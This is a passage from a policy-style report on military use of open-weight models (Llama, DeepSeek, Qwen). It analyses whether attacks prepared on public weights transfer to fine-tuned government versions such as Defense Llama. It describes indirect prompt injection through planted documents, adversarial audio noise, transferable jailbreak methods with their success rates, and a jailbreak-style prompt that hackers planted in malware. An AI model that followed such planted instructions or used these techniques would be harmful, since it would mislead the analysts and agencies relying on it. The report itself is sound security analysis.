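Researchers at Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in war games. Other papers proposed using Llama to summarize police incident reports, classify events and help officers decide which calls to answer first. Cheung mentions that police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, were studying such techniques.

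Cheung told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to use open American language models, and the papers support that. His written study goes further, concluding that the adaptations "are improving the country's national defense capabilities", but he describes simulations, proposals and a chatbot test. None of this work involved an attack on an American system.

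### Meta's reply and the limits of a licence

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was unauthorized and broke its acceptable use policy. A spokesperson added that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

The word "outdated" was fair, especially if the model was the original LLaMA, but "single" was wrong because the AVIC and Norinco researchers had used Llama 2. According to Haver, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology also applied in October 2024 for a patent on processing satellite images with language models. The application repeatedly mentions Llama 2 and Code Llama, a version for programming.

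Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which covered the original model, had already banned use for "military purposes" and for research on surveillance. The ChatBIT team evidently did not expect trouble from Meta, since it named its base model in a journal that the National University of Defense Technology publishes.

Outsiders learned of ChatBIT only because its developers published an article, and even then Meta had little legal leverage over them. A Chinese court is unlikely to punish the PLA for breaking an American company's terms, and an American judgment would be hard to collect. Cheung calls Meta's licence restrictions "paper tigers." The 2023 takedown requests worked against Hugging Face and GitHub because both are American companies with a business to protect.

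Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, is the first-named inventor on a patent application his institute filed in December 2024, about six weeks after Meta's objection. The application proposes fine-tuning a general language model to write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. Haver reports that it mentions Llama alongside several Chinese models.

William Hannas, the lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar" because its best scientists collaborate so closely with American ones. His argument is about AI research as a whole. Publishing the weights may still have made a difference, since a team that could not download a model would have had to train its own or send its questions to someone else's service.

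### Did the report prompt Meta's announcement?

Reuters published its story on a Friday, and Meta announced the exception for US agencies and contractors the following Monday. Some readers naturally took the announcement as a response to the story. Acen, for example, describes ChatBIT and then notes that Meta "adjusted its policy" in November.

But Meta had started earlier. On 30 October, two days before the Reuters story, Mark Zuckerberg told investors on an earnings call that Meta was working with the public sector to get Llama adopted across the US government. Defense Llama already had military users when Meta made the announcement, and Meta is unlikely to have recruited its 14 partner companies over a weekend.

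The Reuters story may still have affected the timing or wording of Meta's announcement. Meta knew about the story before publication because Reuters had asked for comment, and in both its reply and its announcement, Meta presented open American models as part of the competition with China. No public document or statement from Meta shows whether the story influenced the announcement, and the order of events is not enough to tell.

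### The shift to DeepSeek and Qwen

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, both with open weights. In February, the PLA and the defense industry began naming DeepSeek in procurement documents. By late May, Haver had found over 150 such references, some involving the same documents, and significantly fewer to other Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen. A Reuters review that autumn, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders and Qwen in one.

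Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of documents over six months. That is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, though the PLA presumably does not advertise its most sensitive purchases. The requests cover a wide range of work:

- McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui province for a cyber range, a network on which personnel practice hacking and defense. The unit wanted it to work with DeepSeek and to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration."
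- Another unit asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract key information, write documents and analyze flight paths. Other requests concerned the control of groups of unmanned vehicles and "psychological attack."
- IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports a request from May 2026 for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models that could run on an internal military network without internet access. The buyer wanted them for developing software and AI agents.
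- In July 2026 the military sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and support clinical decisions.

The requirement for an isolated network is the same one that draws American agencies to open weights.

A tender shows what a unit wants to buy, not what it received or whether the product worked. The investigation that IANS summarized, by two committees of the US House of Representatives, did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick caution that their documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. Contractors can also be unreliable. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) reports that Shanxi 100 Trust, which had won one of the PLA's biggest DeepSeek contracts, was banned by the PLA from military procurement for a year because it submitted falsified bids.

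A few examples suggest actual use. A senior aircraft designer at AVIC said in 2025 that his team was working with DeepSeek. TRS, a software company, says it built an open-source intelligence model with DeepSeek's technology and that the model's customers included the PLA's National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. Norinco unveiled a vehicle, the P60, that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometers per hour. These examples are stronger evidence than a tender, although Haver warns that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work.

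Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. The Jamestown Foundation cites experts at a PLA army academy who found R1 too large for small drones and wrote that V3 sometimes made risky tactical suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other Chinese analysts worry that the openness of DeepSeek's software could expose code and help an enemy manipulate the system. American agencies can also download DeepSeek's weights, so the PLA, like the Pentagon, has to consider that an adversary may hold the same model it uses.

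### Does Llama still matter to the PLA?

Llama probably matters much less to the PLA as a tool than it did in 2024. The notices that the House committees cited name DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax and Zhipu's GLM, all of them Chinese. The Chinese government wants what it calls "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology. Cheung also found researchers complaining that Llama had been trained on too little Chinese text and too little military material. Chinese models have improved as well. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), NIST identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber operations.

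Chinese military researchers may be using Llama through models with other names. McFaul and Bresnick found a May 2025 request from a PLA laboratory for 16 Nvidia chips to run research with Qwen-32B and "DeepSeek-70B." They do not identify the second model, but it was probably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek had made that January by training a version of Llama 3 on R1's outputs. If so, the laboratory was planning to use Meta's weights, perhaps without thinking of them as Meta's. Such derivatives are hard to count. Qwen alone had more than 100,000 on Hugging Face by March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission.

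Chinese military researchers have also used American models whose weights were never published. Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, many of which describe distillation. In one, members of a PLA intelligence and cyber unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize military source code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for monitoring social media. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

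Distillation passes on only some of a model's abilities and does not give the researchers its weights, which they do have for Llama. The PLA could therefore still study Llama for weaknesses after its own units have moved to Chinese models, because American forces may be running a descendant of it. None of the papers, patents or tenders described here shows Chinese researchers doing this, though a military that was doing so would have little reason to publish the results.

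## What does an adversary gain from holding the same weights?

A foreign military that downloads Llama can use the model to help its own staff, as the ChatBIT team tried to do. It can also practice attacks on its copy before trying them on someone else's. That practice is useful only because American agencies and their contractors run models derived from the same weights and have said so, while a chatbot would be just as useful if no American agency had ever used Llama.

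### What the weights add

Most outsiders who attack a language model have only what NIST calls query access, through a hosted service. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists several ways a service's owner can make these attacks harder. The owner can log what users send, ban those who look malicious, cap the number of queries and withhold the probabilities behind each answer.

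Account bans and monitoring don't work against an adversary who has his own copy of the weights, because he can try a million attacks on his own hardware without the target's owner ever knowing. On a hosted service, a failed attack may get his account banned and show the defender what he is working on.

An adversary with the weights can also see inside the model. A chatbot's user sees only the output text, while someone with the weights sees the probability of every word the model might have produced and the intermediate numbers it calculated along the way. Tan and colleagues took inputs that had worked on a public model and found that a simple classifier, using only that model's intermediate numbers, could distinguish those that also worked on a fine-tuned descendant from those that didn't. An attacker who can't see the real system's replies can therefore make an informed guess about which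 inputs will work on it.

Surrogate models help an attacker guess which inputs will work on the target. Tan and colleagues assume that the attacker trains his surrogates on subjects unrelated to the target's. A foreign military could build closer surrogates of Defense Llama, because Scale AI has described the kinds of text it used and the US military publishes much of its doctrine. The surrogates would still be rough, but an input that works on five of them is more likely to work on Defense Llama than one that works on the public model alone. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers used this approach to get past Proofpoint's commercial email protection, by training an imitation of it and applying what they learned to the real system.

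An attacker's knowledge of an open-weight model also stays useful. Tan and colleagues call flaws that descendants inherit from a public model "scalable, transferable, and long-lived" because they could affect many private models at once, including some that nobody has deployed yet. The developer of a hosted model may change it at any time and break an attack without knowing the attack exists. If an agency keeps Llama 3 for years, its adversary has the same model to attack for all that time.

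These advantages are easy to overrate when the attacker can already query the target. Against classifiers, which sort inputs into categories as a spam filter does, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques succeed with query access alone, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries. Having the weights would save such an attacker some time. An attacker cannot query a model on a classified network, so he can test his attacks only on the public model and related models.

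### What the weights leave out

The attacker doesn't have the fine-tuned weights and can't check how closely his surrogate models resemble them. Researchers have measured how much this matters for several kinds of attack, with mixed results. The attacker also lacks nearly everything that surrounds the model.

A model's answer depends on all the text it receives, including the agency's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents the software has retrieved. An adversary testing inputs on their own copy has to guess these. They don't know whether the analyst will ask for a summary, a translation or a list of names, or whether the software will split their document and pass on only one piece. An input that works in their tests may therefore have no effect on the agency's system.

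On the open internet, an outsider can try asking an agent for this information. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud company sent AI agents prompts seeking local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company did this as part of its anti-abuse measures and says it will stop. An agent on an isolated network cannot send back an answer.

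An adversary also can't learn from Llama's weights which tools an agency has connected to its model. Those tools largely determine how much damage an attack can do. A model that only writes text can mislead the analyst who reads it, but an agent with permission to run code or change records could carry out the attacker's instructions itself.

Finally, having the weights doesn't give an attacker a way to deliver an input to the target or see what happens next. He may never learn whether anyone loaded his document, whether the model reacted, or whether the analyst noticed something odd. He can send more documents to improve his chances, but each one could also expose the attempt, and a defender who finds one can study the text.

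### How a document can give orders

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stretch of text. That text includes the agency's standing instructions, the analyst's question and the captured report, and the model has only its training to help it tell which parts are instructions to follow and which are data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands typed into a field meant for data.

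Such attacks can be direct or indirect, depending on who carries them out. In a direct attack, the attacker is the model's user. In an indirect attack, a third party plants text in something the model will read, and the user is often the victim. The third party needs what NIST calls resource control, the ability to alter a document, web page or other source that the system takes in. Indirect attacks suit a foreign military because they don't require an account, a password or a connection to the network.

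An attacker can also make a model misidentify a spoken word or an object by slightly altering the audio or image, without using any instructions.

### Routes into an isolated network

Even an air-gapped network takes in foreign material. When Clegg announced the exception for American agencies, he suggested that language models could help track terrorist financing and strengthen cyber defenses. Both jobs involve reading material that hostile people have written. Such material could arrive by several routes:

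- **Collected documents.** An adversary writes many of the messages, reports and websites that an agency collects, and he can put out any number of variants. He can also hide text in parts of a file that a human reader doesn't normally see.
- **Intercepted speech.** An agency might have a speech recognition model transcribe calls before anyone reads them. In *TransferBreaker*, the attacker adds noise at least 27 decibels below the level of the speech, or about a five-hundredth of its power, so that listeners barely notice it. An adversary who suspected that someone was listening could do this to his own calls. However, the noise in that study goes straight into the recording, while a real radio or telephone link would add distortion of its own and might spoil the effect.
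- **Imagery.** An adversary controls much of what a satellite or drone photographs on his territory. Researchers have fooled a road sign classifier with black and white stickers and a face recognition system with printed eyeglass frames. Markings of this kind have to keep working as the distance, angle and light change.
- **Supplier files.** Contractors outside the classified network write manuals, parts lists and software documentation. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, reports a recent break-in in the industry that produces many of these files. An intruder who can read a supplier's documents may be able to change them too, though that would be a further step.

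Llama is relevant to only some of these routes. Most versions handle text, so an attack on speech would target whichever transcription model the agency uses. OpenAI's Whisper, a transcription model included in *TransferBreaker*, is also free to download.

### What the attacker might want

NIST sorts attackers' aims into four groups: making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong results, extracting private information, and getting it to do things its owner has forbidden. Wrong results are the most plausible aim against an isolated network. Extraction is much harder there, because the published demonstrations generally need the model to send the stolen data to an outside destination, such as a web address the attacker controls.

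For example, Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which planted text caused a model to summarize its sources incorrectly or repeat information the attacker had chosen. An analyst who reads the sources will catch this, but analysts use summaries so that they don't have to read the sources.

The same experiments made models suppress particular sources. A military adversary may prefer this. An officer might question a strange claim about an air defense site, but is less likely to notice that a list of 40 sites should have had 41. Suppression also doesn't require the attacker to make the model produce any particular sentence.

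The attacker in *TransferBreaker* has the cruder aim of causing as many transcription errors as possible, anywhere in the recording. *TransferBreaker* measures success by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the length of the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100 percent. A linguist can easily recognize a badly garbled transcript and go back to the recording, but in an agency with far more recordings than linguists, the transcript might go unread. Other researchers have altered a recording so that it sounds almost unchanged to a person but a model transcribes it as any sentence they choose. That would be more dangerous, but they had full access to the model they were attacking.

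Finally, the model may follow a planted instruction. In one published example, the attacker tells a chatbot that it may not use its search tool, so the user gets an answer based on less information than he expects. With an agent, the instruction could replace the user's task with the attacker's. The attacker has to guess which tools the agent has, so a simple instruction that would work in many systems is a safer choice than an elaborate one.

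### Why jailbreaks are a poor guide

Much of the research on attacks that carry over from public to private language models is about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Tan and colleagues use the example of a question about how to make a bomb. The attack succeeds if another language model judges the answer to be harmful.

That test is sensible for a company whose chatbot is open to the public, where a user may be the threat. On a classified network, the users are cleared staff, and Scale AI built Defense Llama to answer their questions, including those about munitions.

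The outsider has little use for a jailbreak either. He can't see the Pentagon model's answers, and if he wants Llama to discuss weapons, he can train the refusals out of his own copy. Making the Pentagon's model give a logistics officer bomb-making instructions would only reveal the attack.

An agency can't infer from a high jailbreak success rate how often a planted document would distort a summary. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse, which covers a limited set of subjects and which a military contractor may have weakened. A planted instruction to leave out a paragraph may not involve any of those subjects, but it has to override the user's real request. It could succeed more often or less often than a jailbreak, so an agency would have to test it separately.

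Jailbreak research is still partly relevant. Vassilev and colleagues note that jailbreaking overlaps with prompt injection, since an attacker can plant a jailbreak in a document to override the system's standing instructions. Jailbreak experiments also show whether a weakness in the public model survives fine-tuning. A disloyal employee might use a jailbreak to get at documents that the model can read and he can't, although he could try this on a closed model too.

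### Maintenance documents and mission planning

Two of the uses that Meta named in 2024, Oracle's aircraft maintenance summaries and Scale AI's mission planning, show that what an adversary gains from holding the same weights depends heavily on the setting.

Maintenance documents come mainly from manufacturers and the military itself, so a foreign attacker would first have to break into one of them or into a supplier. An attacker who can change the manual might not need the AI, because he can alter a pressure or an inspection interval and mislead technicians whether they read the page or a summary of it. Attacking the model makes sense if somebody compares the visible text with an approved original but overlooks text hidden in the file. The attacker could then use hidden text to make the summary wrong while the manual still looks correct.

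The technician can also check Llama's answer against the aircraft. If Llama identifies the wrong component, he replaces it, finds the fault is still there and looks again. That keeps the plane on the ground longer, which an adversary might well consider worthwhile. A summary that leaves out an inspection is more serious because nothing seems wrong until the part fails.

Mission planning is easier for an adversary to reach, because planners study him and some of the material they use comes from him. In Scale AI's demonstration for DefenseScoop, one question was about the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. A system that answered it from stored reports could well draw on statements, manuals or messages written by Iranians. The attacker doesn't know planners' exact questions, but he can be fairly sure that somebody will ask about his air defenses. He doesn't have to get the timing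 right either. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which a single planted document in a system's store was enough to manipulate its answers.

Holding the same weights helps an adversary write a document that a person reads one way and the model another. A planner who checked the original would find nothing alarming in it, but the model's summary would be wrong. Ordinary forgeries, which armies used long before language models, don't require the weights. If a forged order says that a brigade has moved north, Llama can mislead the planner just by summarizing it accurately.

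That is a real advantage, but it depends on the agency collecting the document, the software retrieving it for the right question, the fine-tuned model reacting as the public one did, and the staff accepting the result without comparing it with other sources. Mission planning is at greater risk than the other use because the consequences could be much worse than a grounded aircraft, and staff might not discover the error until the operation was under way.

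### Has anyone done this?

There appears to be no public record of a foreign state using a public model's weights to attack a government's deployed version of it. There also appears to be no confirmed public case of prompt injection against a classified military system, whether its model was open or closed.

*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) describes the closest known case, a malicious script containing a fake request about nuclear weapons. The hackers added the request to manipulate the safety filters of AI tools that might analyze the code. *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) identifies the group as UAC-0099. The trick is a reverse jailbreak, since the attacker benefits if the model refuses to continue. A model like Defense Llama, which its developer trained to refuse less,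 might be harder to stop this way.

This shows that a state-aligned group has planted text intended for an adversary's AI tools in material that defenders were likely to collect. It is not evidence of an attack on a particular government deployment, and an attacker could guess without a model's weights that a question about nuclear weapons may trigger a refusal.

Prompt injection is also common on the public web, though most of it is crude. In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. Google searched for typical phrases, had its Gemini model classify the results and checked them by hand. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, or instructions for them to stay away. A few were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but these looked mostly like experiments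 by individual website owners. Malicious examples rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search for familiar phrases would probably miss an injection carefully prepared by an intelligence service.

Attackers have often managed without sophisticated methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical optimization common in the research literature. Criminals who can try thousands of pages have little reason to do more, but a military intelligence service with one chance to get a document into a planning system has a much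 stronger reason to test its attack first.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. An agency that discovered such an attack on a classified network would probably keep it secret, and a successful attack might look like an ordinary mistake by the model. Language models leave things out of summaries even when nobody is attacking them, so an analyst who found an omission would have little reason to suspect an attack.

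## Do attacks prepared on the public model work on a fine-tuned version?

There is no public case to study, so the best evidence comes from laboratory tests. Researchers fine-tune a public model, prepare attacks using only the original, and try those attacks on the fine-tuned version. Many of the attacks still work. The share that works depends heavily on the attacker's method and less on how the defender fine-tuned the model.

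### Speech recognition

*TransferBreaker* tests four public speech models: two versions of Whisper, plus Wav2Vec2 and MMS. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, which produced twelve "private" models. They then added noise to about four hours of test recordings in each language. To design the noise, they used the public model's weights, without consulting the fine-tuned models, to calculate which small changes in the sound would most increase the public model's errors. They made those changes and repeated the process 50 times, keeping the noise within a fixed loudness.

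The fine-tuned models had an average word error rate of 16.4 percent on clean recordings and 92.6 percent on the altered ones. The least affected model, a version of Whisper fine-tuned on Polish, had an error rate of 68.4 percent on the altered recordings. The same noise had raised the public models' average error rate to about 136 percent, so fine-tuning removed roughly a third of the errors, but the transcripts were still useless.

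Fine-tuning on more data barely protected the models. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned one Whisper model and Wav2Vec2 on recordings of Polish parliamentary debates and measured the errors at intervals between 30 and 1,000 hours of data. Accuracy on clean speech improved steadily, but the error rate under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82 percent. Whisper models fine-tuned on less than three hours of Finnish or Vietnamese were also vulnerable, with error rates of 96.3 and 94.3 percent under attack.

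The altered recordings remained easy for a person to understand. They scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility and 3.0 out of about 4.5 on a measure of sound quality. The main flaw was a faint, steady hiss, most noticeable in pauses between words.

Whisper's errors can also be hard to spot in the transcript. In one example, a speaker says in Portuguese that a train reached the station ten minutes late. Whisper transcribed the altered recording as a credit to a volunteer subtitling community and a thank-you to the audience for watching. The text is fluent, so an analyst who read only the transcript might take it for what the speaker said. Wav2Vec2 and MMS tend to break words into misspelled fragments, which are easier to notice. The attacker did not choose the false text for any of these models, and doing so would be harder.

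Using this attack on a real intercept would also be harder. The researchers calculated separate noise for each finished recording, which suits a message recorded in advance better than a live conversation. They also found that the kind of compression mobile phones use was enough to raise the fine-tuned Whisper model's error rate on ordinary Polish speech from 9.6 to 17.8 percent. But those recordings contained no attack noise, so the test doesn't show whether the noise would survive a phone call. The researchers give no error bars because repeating the training would have cost too much, but this matters little here because all twelve models failed badly.

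### Jailbreaks on text models

Tan and colleagues ran a similar test on text models. They used eight public chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights: three from the Llama family, two versions of Qwen, and one each of DeepSeek, Gemma and Baichuan. They fine-tuned each model separately on five public datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics) to produce 40 private models. For each of 100 harmful requests, they prepared a jailbreak on the public model and tried it on the fine-tuned versions. Before the attacks, both the public and the fine-tuned models refused almost all of these requests.

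The researchers report a transfer success rate, the share of prepared inputs that succeed on both the public model and the target. For N inputs, it is

TSR = (1/N) × Σ P(xᵢ) × T(xᵢ)

where P(xᵢ) is 1 if input xᵢ succeeds on the public model and 0 if it fails, and T(xᵢ) is the same for the target. An input that fails on the public model counts as a failure whatever it does to the target. A low rate can therefore mean that few attacks worked in the first place, or that many worked on the public model but did not carry over.

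For Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate varied widely by method. GCG, a standard method that uses a model's weights to search for text to add to a request, reached 12.4 percent when prepared on the public model and 34.8 percent when the attacker had full access to the fine-tuned target. The researchers' own method, designed for transfer, reached 75.8 percent without any access to the target. Across the eight public models, its average ranged from 62.6 percent for Llama 2 13B to 89.0 percent for DeepSeek.

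Tan and colleagues use the classifier that predicts transfer to guide their search, so it favors inputs likely to work on fine-tuned versions too. In their tests on the public Llama 3 8B itself, GCG succeeded 34 percent of the time and their method 96 percent. Dividing the transfer rates by these figures suggests that roughly 36 percent of GCG's successes carried over to fine-tuned versions, compared with 79 percent for their method. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two sets of tests.

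Access to the target can still help an attacker. The 34.8 and 75.8 percent figures come from different methods, and an attacker who could run the stronger one directly on the target would presumably do better still. With full access to the target, AutoDAN, another established method, beat the new method on four of the eight model families, including the DeepSeek versions, where it succeeded every time.

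A weak test could easily mislead a defender. An agency that used GCG to attack its own fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B might find that about one in eight inputs prepared on the public model worked, and decide that fine-tuning had largely solved the problem. Most of the other existing methods that Tan and colleagues adapted to this setting also did poorly on Llama 3 8B, and the best of them succeeded 36.8 percent of the time. An attacker with the newer method would succeed about twice as often.

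Once the attacker has some surrogate models, the newer method takes about three minutes to prepare one input, compared with about ten for GCG. In a test on a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, its transfer success rate was 59 percent with one surrogate and 67 percent with three.

The surrogates did not have to resemble the target. Against a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned for programming, the attack succeeded 76 percent of the time using three surrogates that had no programming data. Replacing one of them with a surrogate trained on programming gave 72 percent, but with 100 requests that difference is too small to mean much. If the same holds for military models, a foreign laboratory may gain little from imitating the doctrine and intelligence reports that went into Defense Llama. It could instead use ordinary fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 from the internet.

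### LoRA, alignment training and reduced precision

Deployers often go beyond ordinary fine-tuning or use a different method. They may use LoRA to save memory, train the model further on people's preferences to improve its behavior, or store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Tan and colleagues tested their attack on versions of all eight models with each of these changes. All the versions in the table below were trained on the same dataset of general instructions, and the last column shows the average of the eight published results.

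| Version under attack | Transfer success rate, Llama 3 8B | Average for eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 77% | 75% |
| LoRA | 79% | 77% |
| Further training on human preferences | 71% | 67% |
| 8-bit weights | 83% | 76% |
| 4-bit weights | 77% | 74% |

LoRA gave no protection, which is unsurprising because it leaves the original weights in place. Reducing the precision of the weights made little difference. Training on human preferences lowered the attack success rate for all eight models, but about two thirds of the attacks still worked.

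Scale AI also used this kind of training on Defense Llama, though partly to remove the model's informal tone. The effect on security probably depends more on what the preferences reward than on the technique, so Tan and colleagues' result may be weak evidence of how the training affected Defense Llama's security.

The researchers also varied how long and how aggressively they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, and found no setting that consistently weakened the attack. A version fine-tuned on difficult reasoning problems was about as vulnerable as the others, at 65 percent.

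### Why did the attacks in *Snare* fail?

One result appears to contradict the LoRA figures. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks on three public models, including Llama 3 8B, and tried them on versions adapted with LoRA. The success rate fell to zero on all three.

The adapted versions, however, carried the defense that the paper proposes. Its developers trained the LoRA addition to misdirect an attacker's search, so that the search either stalls or settles on inputs containing rare, recognizable pieces of text. One term in the training preserved the model's usefulness on normal tasks, but the rest targeted jailbreaks. A contractor who used LoRA only to teach Llama about logistics would not get this protection.

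The zero also needs careful interpretation because Du and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it escapes their tracing. In their main tests, 91 of 300 attempts with one method got harmful answers from the defended models, but the reported success rate was zero because all 91 contained enough of the telltale text to be traced. This probably doesn't explain the transfer result. An input prepared on the public model has no particular reason to contain the telltale text, so it would have counted as a success if it had worked.

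Another of their experiments supports the view that the defense mattered more than LoRA. They used the same LoRA settings and harmful requests to train versions to simply refuse. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 29 to 14 percent on Llama 3 8B and from 49 to 20 percent on Vicuna, but on Qwen 2.5 it went from 61 to 62 percent. These attacks were not transferred from the public model, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Tan and colleagues' results, but they show that adding a LoRA layer, even one trained to refuse, doesn't by itself stop jailbreaks.

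Three of the paper's nine authors, including the lead author, work at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and the others work at civilian universities in China and Singapore. Researchers at a Chinese military university have therefore already run attacks on a Llama 3 model, the generation from which Scale AI built Defense Llama. This shows that people inside the PLA's research system have the skills for this kind of work. It is no sign of a plan against American systems, because the researchers were developing a defense, they used published attacks, and Llama 3 is a common test model everywhere.

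### From one model family to another

An attacker may be wrong about which public model the target was fine-tuned from. Tan and colleagues tested this case by preparing attacks on each of their eight public models and trying them on fine-tuned versions of the others. Attacks usually worked best on fine-tuned versions of the model they were prepared on, but many mismatched pairs still had transfer success rates above 60 percent.

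Attacks transferred much better from some models than from others. Those prepared on Llama 3 8B and the two Qwen models carried over well to other families, while those prepared on Llama 2 13B averaged only about 37 percent. Oddly, attacks prepared on the older Qwen model worked better on versions of DeepSeek than on versions of Qwen itself. The researchers don't fully explain this, but part of the reason may be that versions of DeepSeek were among the easiest to attack in most of the tests.

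The choice of public model mattered far more with GCG, an older method. Tan and colleagues used it to prepare attacks on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna together. These attacks succeeded 40.2 percent of the time on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, but only 0.6 percent of the time on versions of the larger Llama 2 13B and 1.4 percent on versions of Llama 3 8B. An adversary limited to GCG would have gained almost nothing against Llama 3 by studying Llama 2, even though Meta made both, and the ChatBIT team used the original LLaMA, which is older than either.

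Given these results, holding exactly the same weights is less of an advantage, but it still helps. A foreign laboratory that knows an agency uses Llama 3 can prepare its attacks on that model and expect better results than one that knows only that the agency uses some open-weight model. The second laboratory could try several public models, though, and might still succeed fairly often.

The researchers also prepared attacks on one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B and tried them on versions fine-tuned from the same public model on other datasets. The attacks worked moderately well on all of them. If a soldier lost a laptop holding a fine-tuned Llama, the enemy could therefore use that model to practice attacks on other units' models, though the public model might serve nearly as well.

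### Why fine-tuning leaves the weakness in place

A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new set, called an internal representation. Fine-tuning usually changes the public weights only slightly, so the same input tends to produce similar representations in the public model and its fine-tuned versions.

Earlier research found that the information a model uses to refuse harmful requests is concentrated in a small part of its representations. A jailbreak changes a request's representation so that it no longer leads to a refusal. If fine-tuning on harmless data leaves that part mostly intact, the same change should also work on the fine-tuned model. Tan and colleagues think this is why jailbreaks carry over.

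Their main evidence is a classifier they trained on the public model's representations of successful jailbreaks, using labels that showed which of these had also worked on four fine-tuned versions. They then had it predict which would work on a fifth. For Llama 2 7B, predictions based on any layer from about the fifteenth onward were right about 75 percent of the time or more, even when the fifth version was trained on mathematics and none of the others were. The public model's representations therefore contain information about whether an attack will transfer to a fine-tuned version.

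A correct prediction doesn't prove that these patterns cause the transfer. The attack provides somewhat stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately pushed inputs toward the patterns. As they gave this goal more weight in the search, the transfer success rate on one version of Llama 2 7B rose from 56 to 66 percent. We would expect this increase if the patterns cause the transfer, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

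The explanation can hold even if fine-tuning changes every part of the model slightly. When the researchers compared Llama 2 7B with its five fine-tuned versions, they found no layers that fine-tuning had clearly left unchanged. This may be why some techniques from image recognition failed on text. One of them targets the early layers of an image model on the assumption that fine-tuning barely changes them. Its adaptation to text reached only 2.8 percent on the fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B.

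The speech results are consistent with this pattern. If fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish mainly teaches a model vocabulary and pronunciation, it could make the model much more accurate on normal speech without changing how it responds to unnatural noise.

### Image models

For many image systems, developers take a simpler approach. They keep the public model's weights fixed and train only a small additional part, often called a head, that turns the model's output into what the task requires. One head might label each area of a photograph, and another might estimate distances.

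Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, tested attacks by someone who has the public model but doesn't know the task. They calculated changes to an image that are hard for a person to see but disturb the public model's representation of it as much as possible. The attacker doesn't need a label or caption for the image.

The same approach sharply reduced performance on very different tasks. One system divides a scene into regions such as road and building, and the overlap between its regions and the correct ones fell from 45 percent to about 1 percent. The typical error of a system that estimates depth roughly tripled. The score of BLIP-2, an image captioning system, fell from 1.29 to 0.07 on a standard measure of similarity to human captions.

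Silva and colleagues attacked systems that added something to an unchanged public model, so the attacker already had an exact copy of the most important part. This makes their tests less relevant to private models whose weights have been changed by fine-tuning. The tests are more relevant to a defense agency that puts its own head on a public image model, and the results suggest that keeping the head secret would give the agency very little protection.

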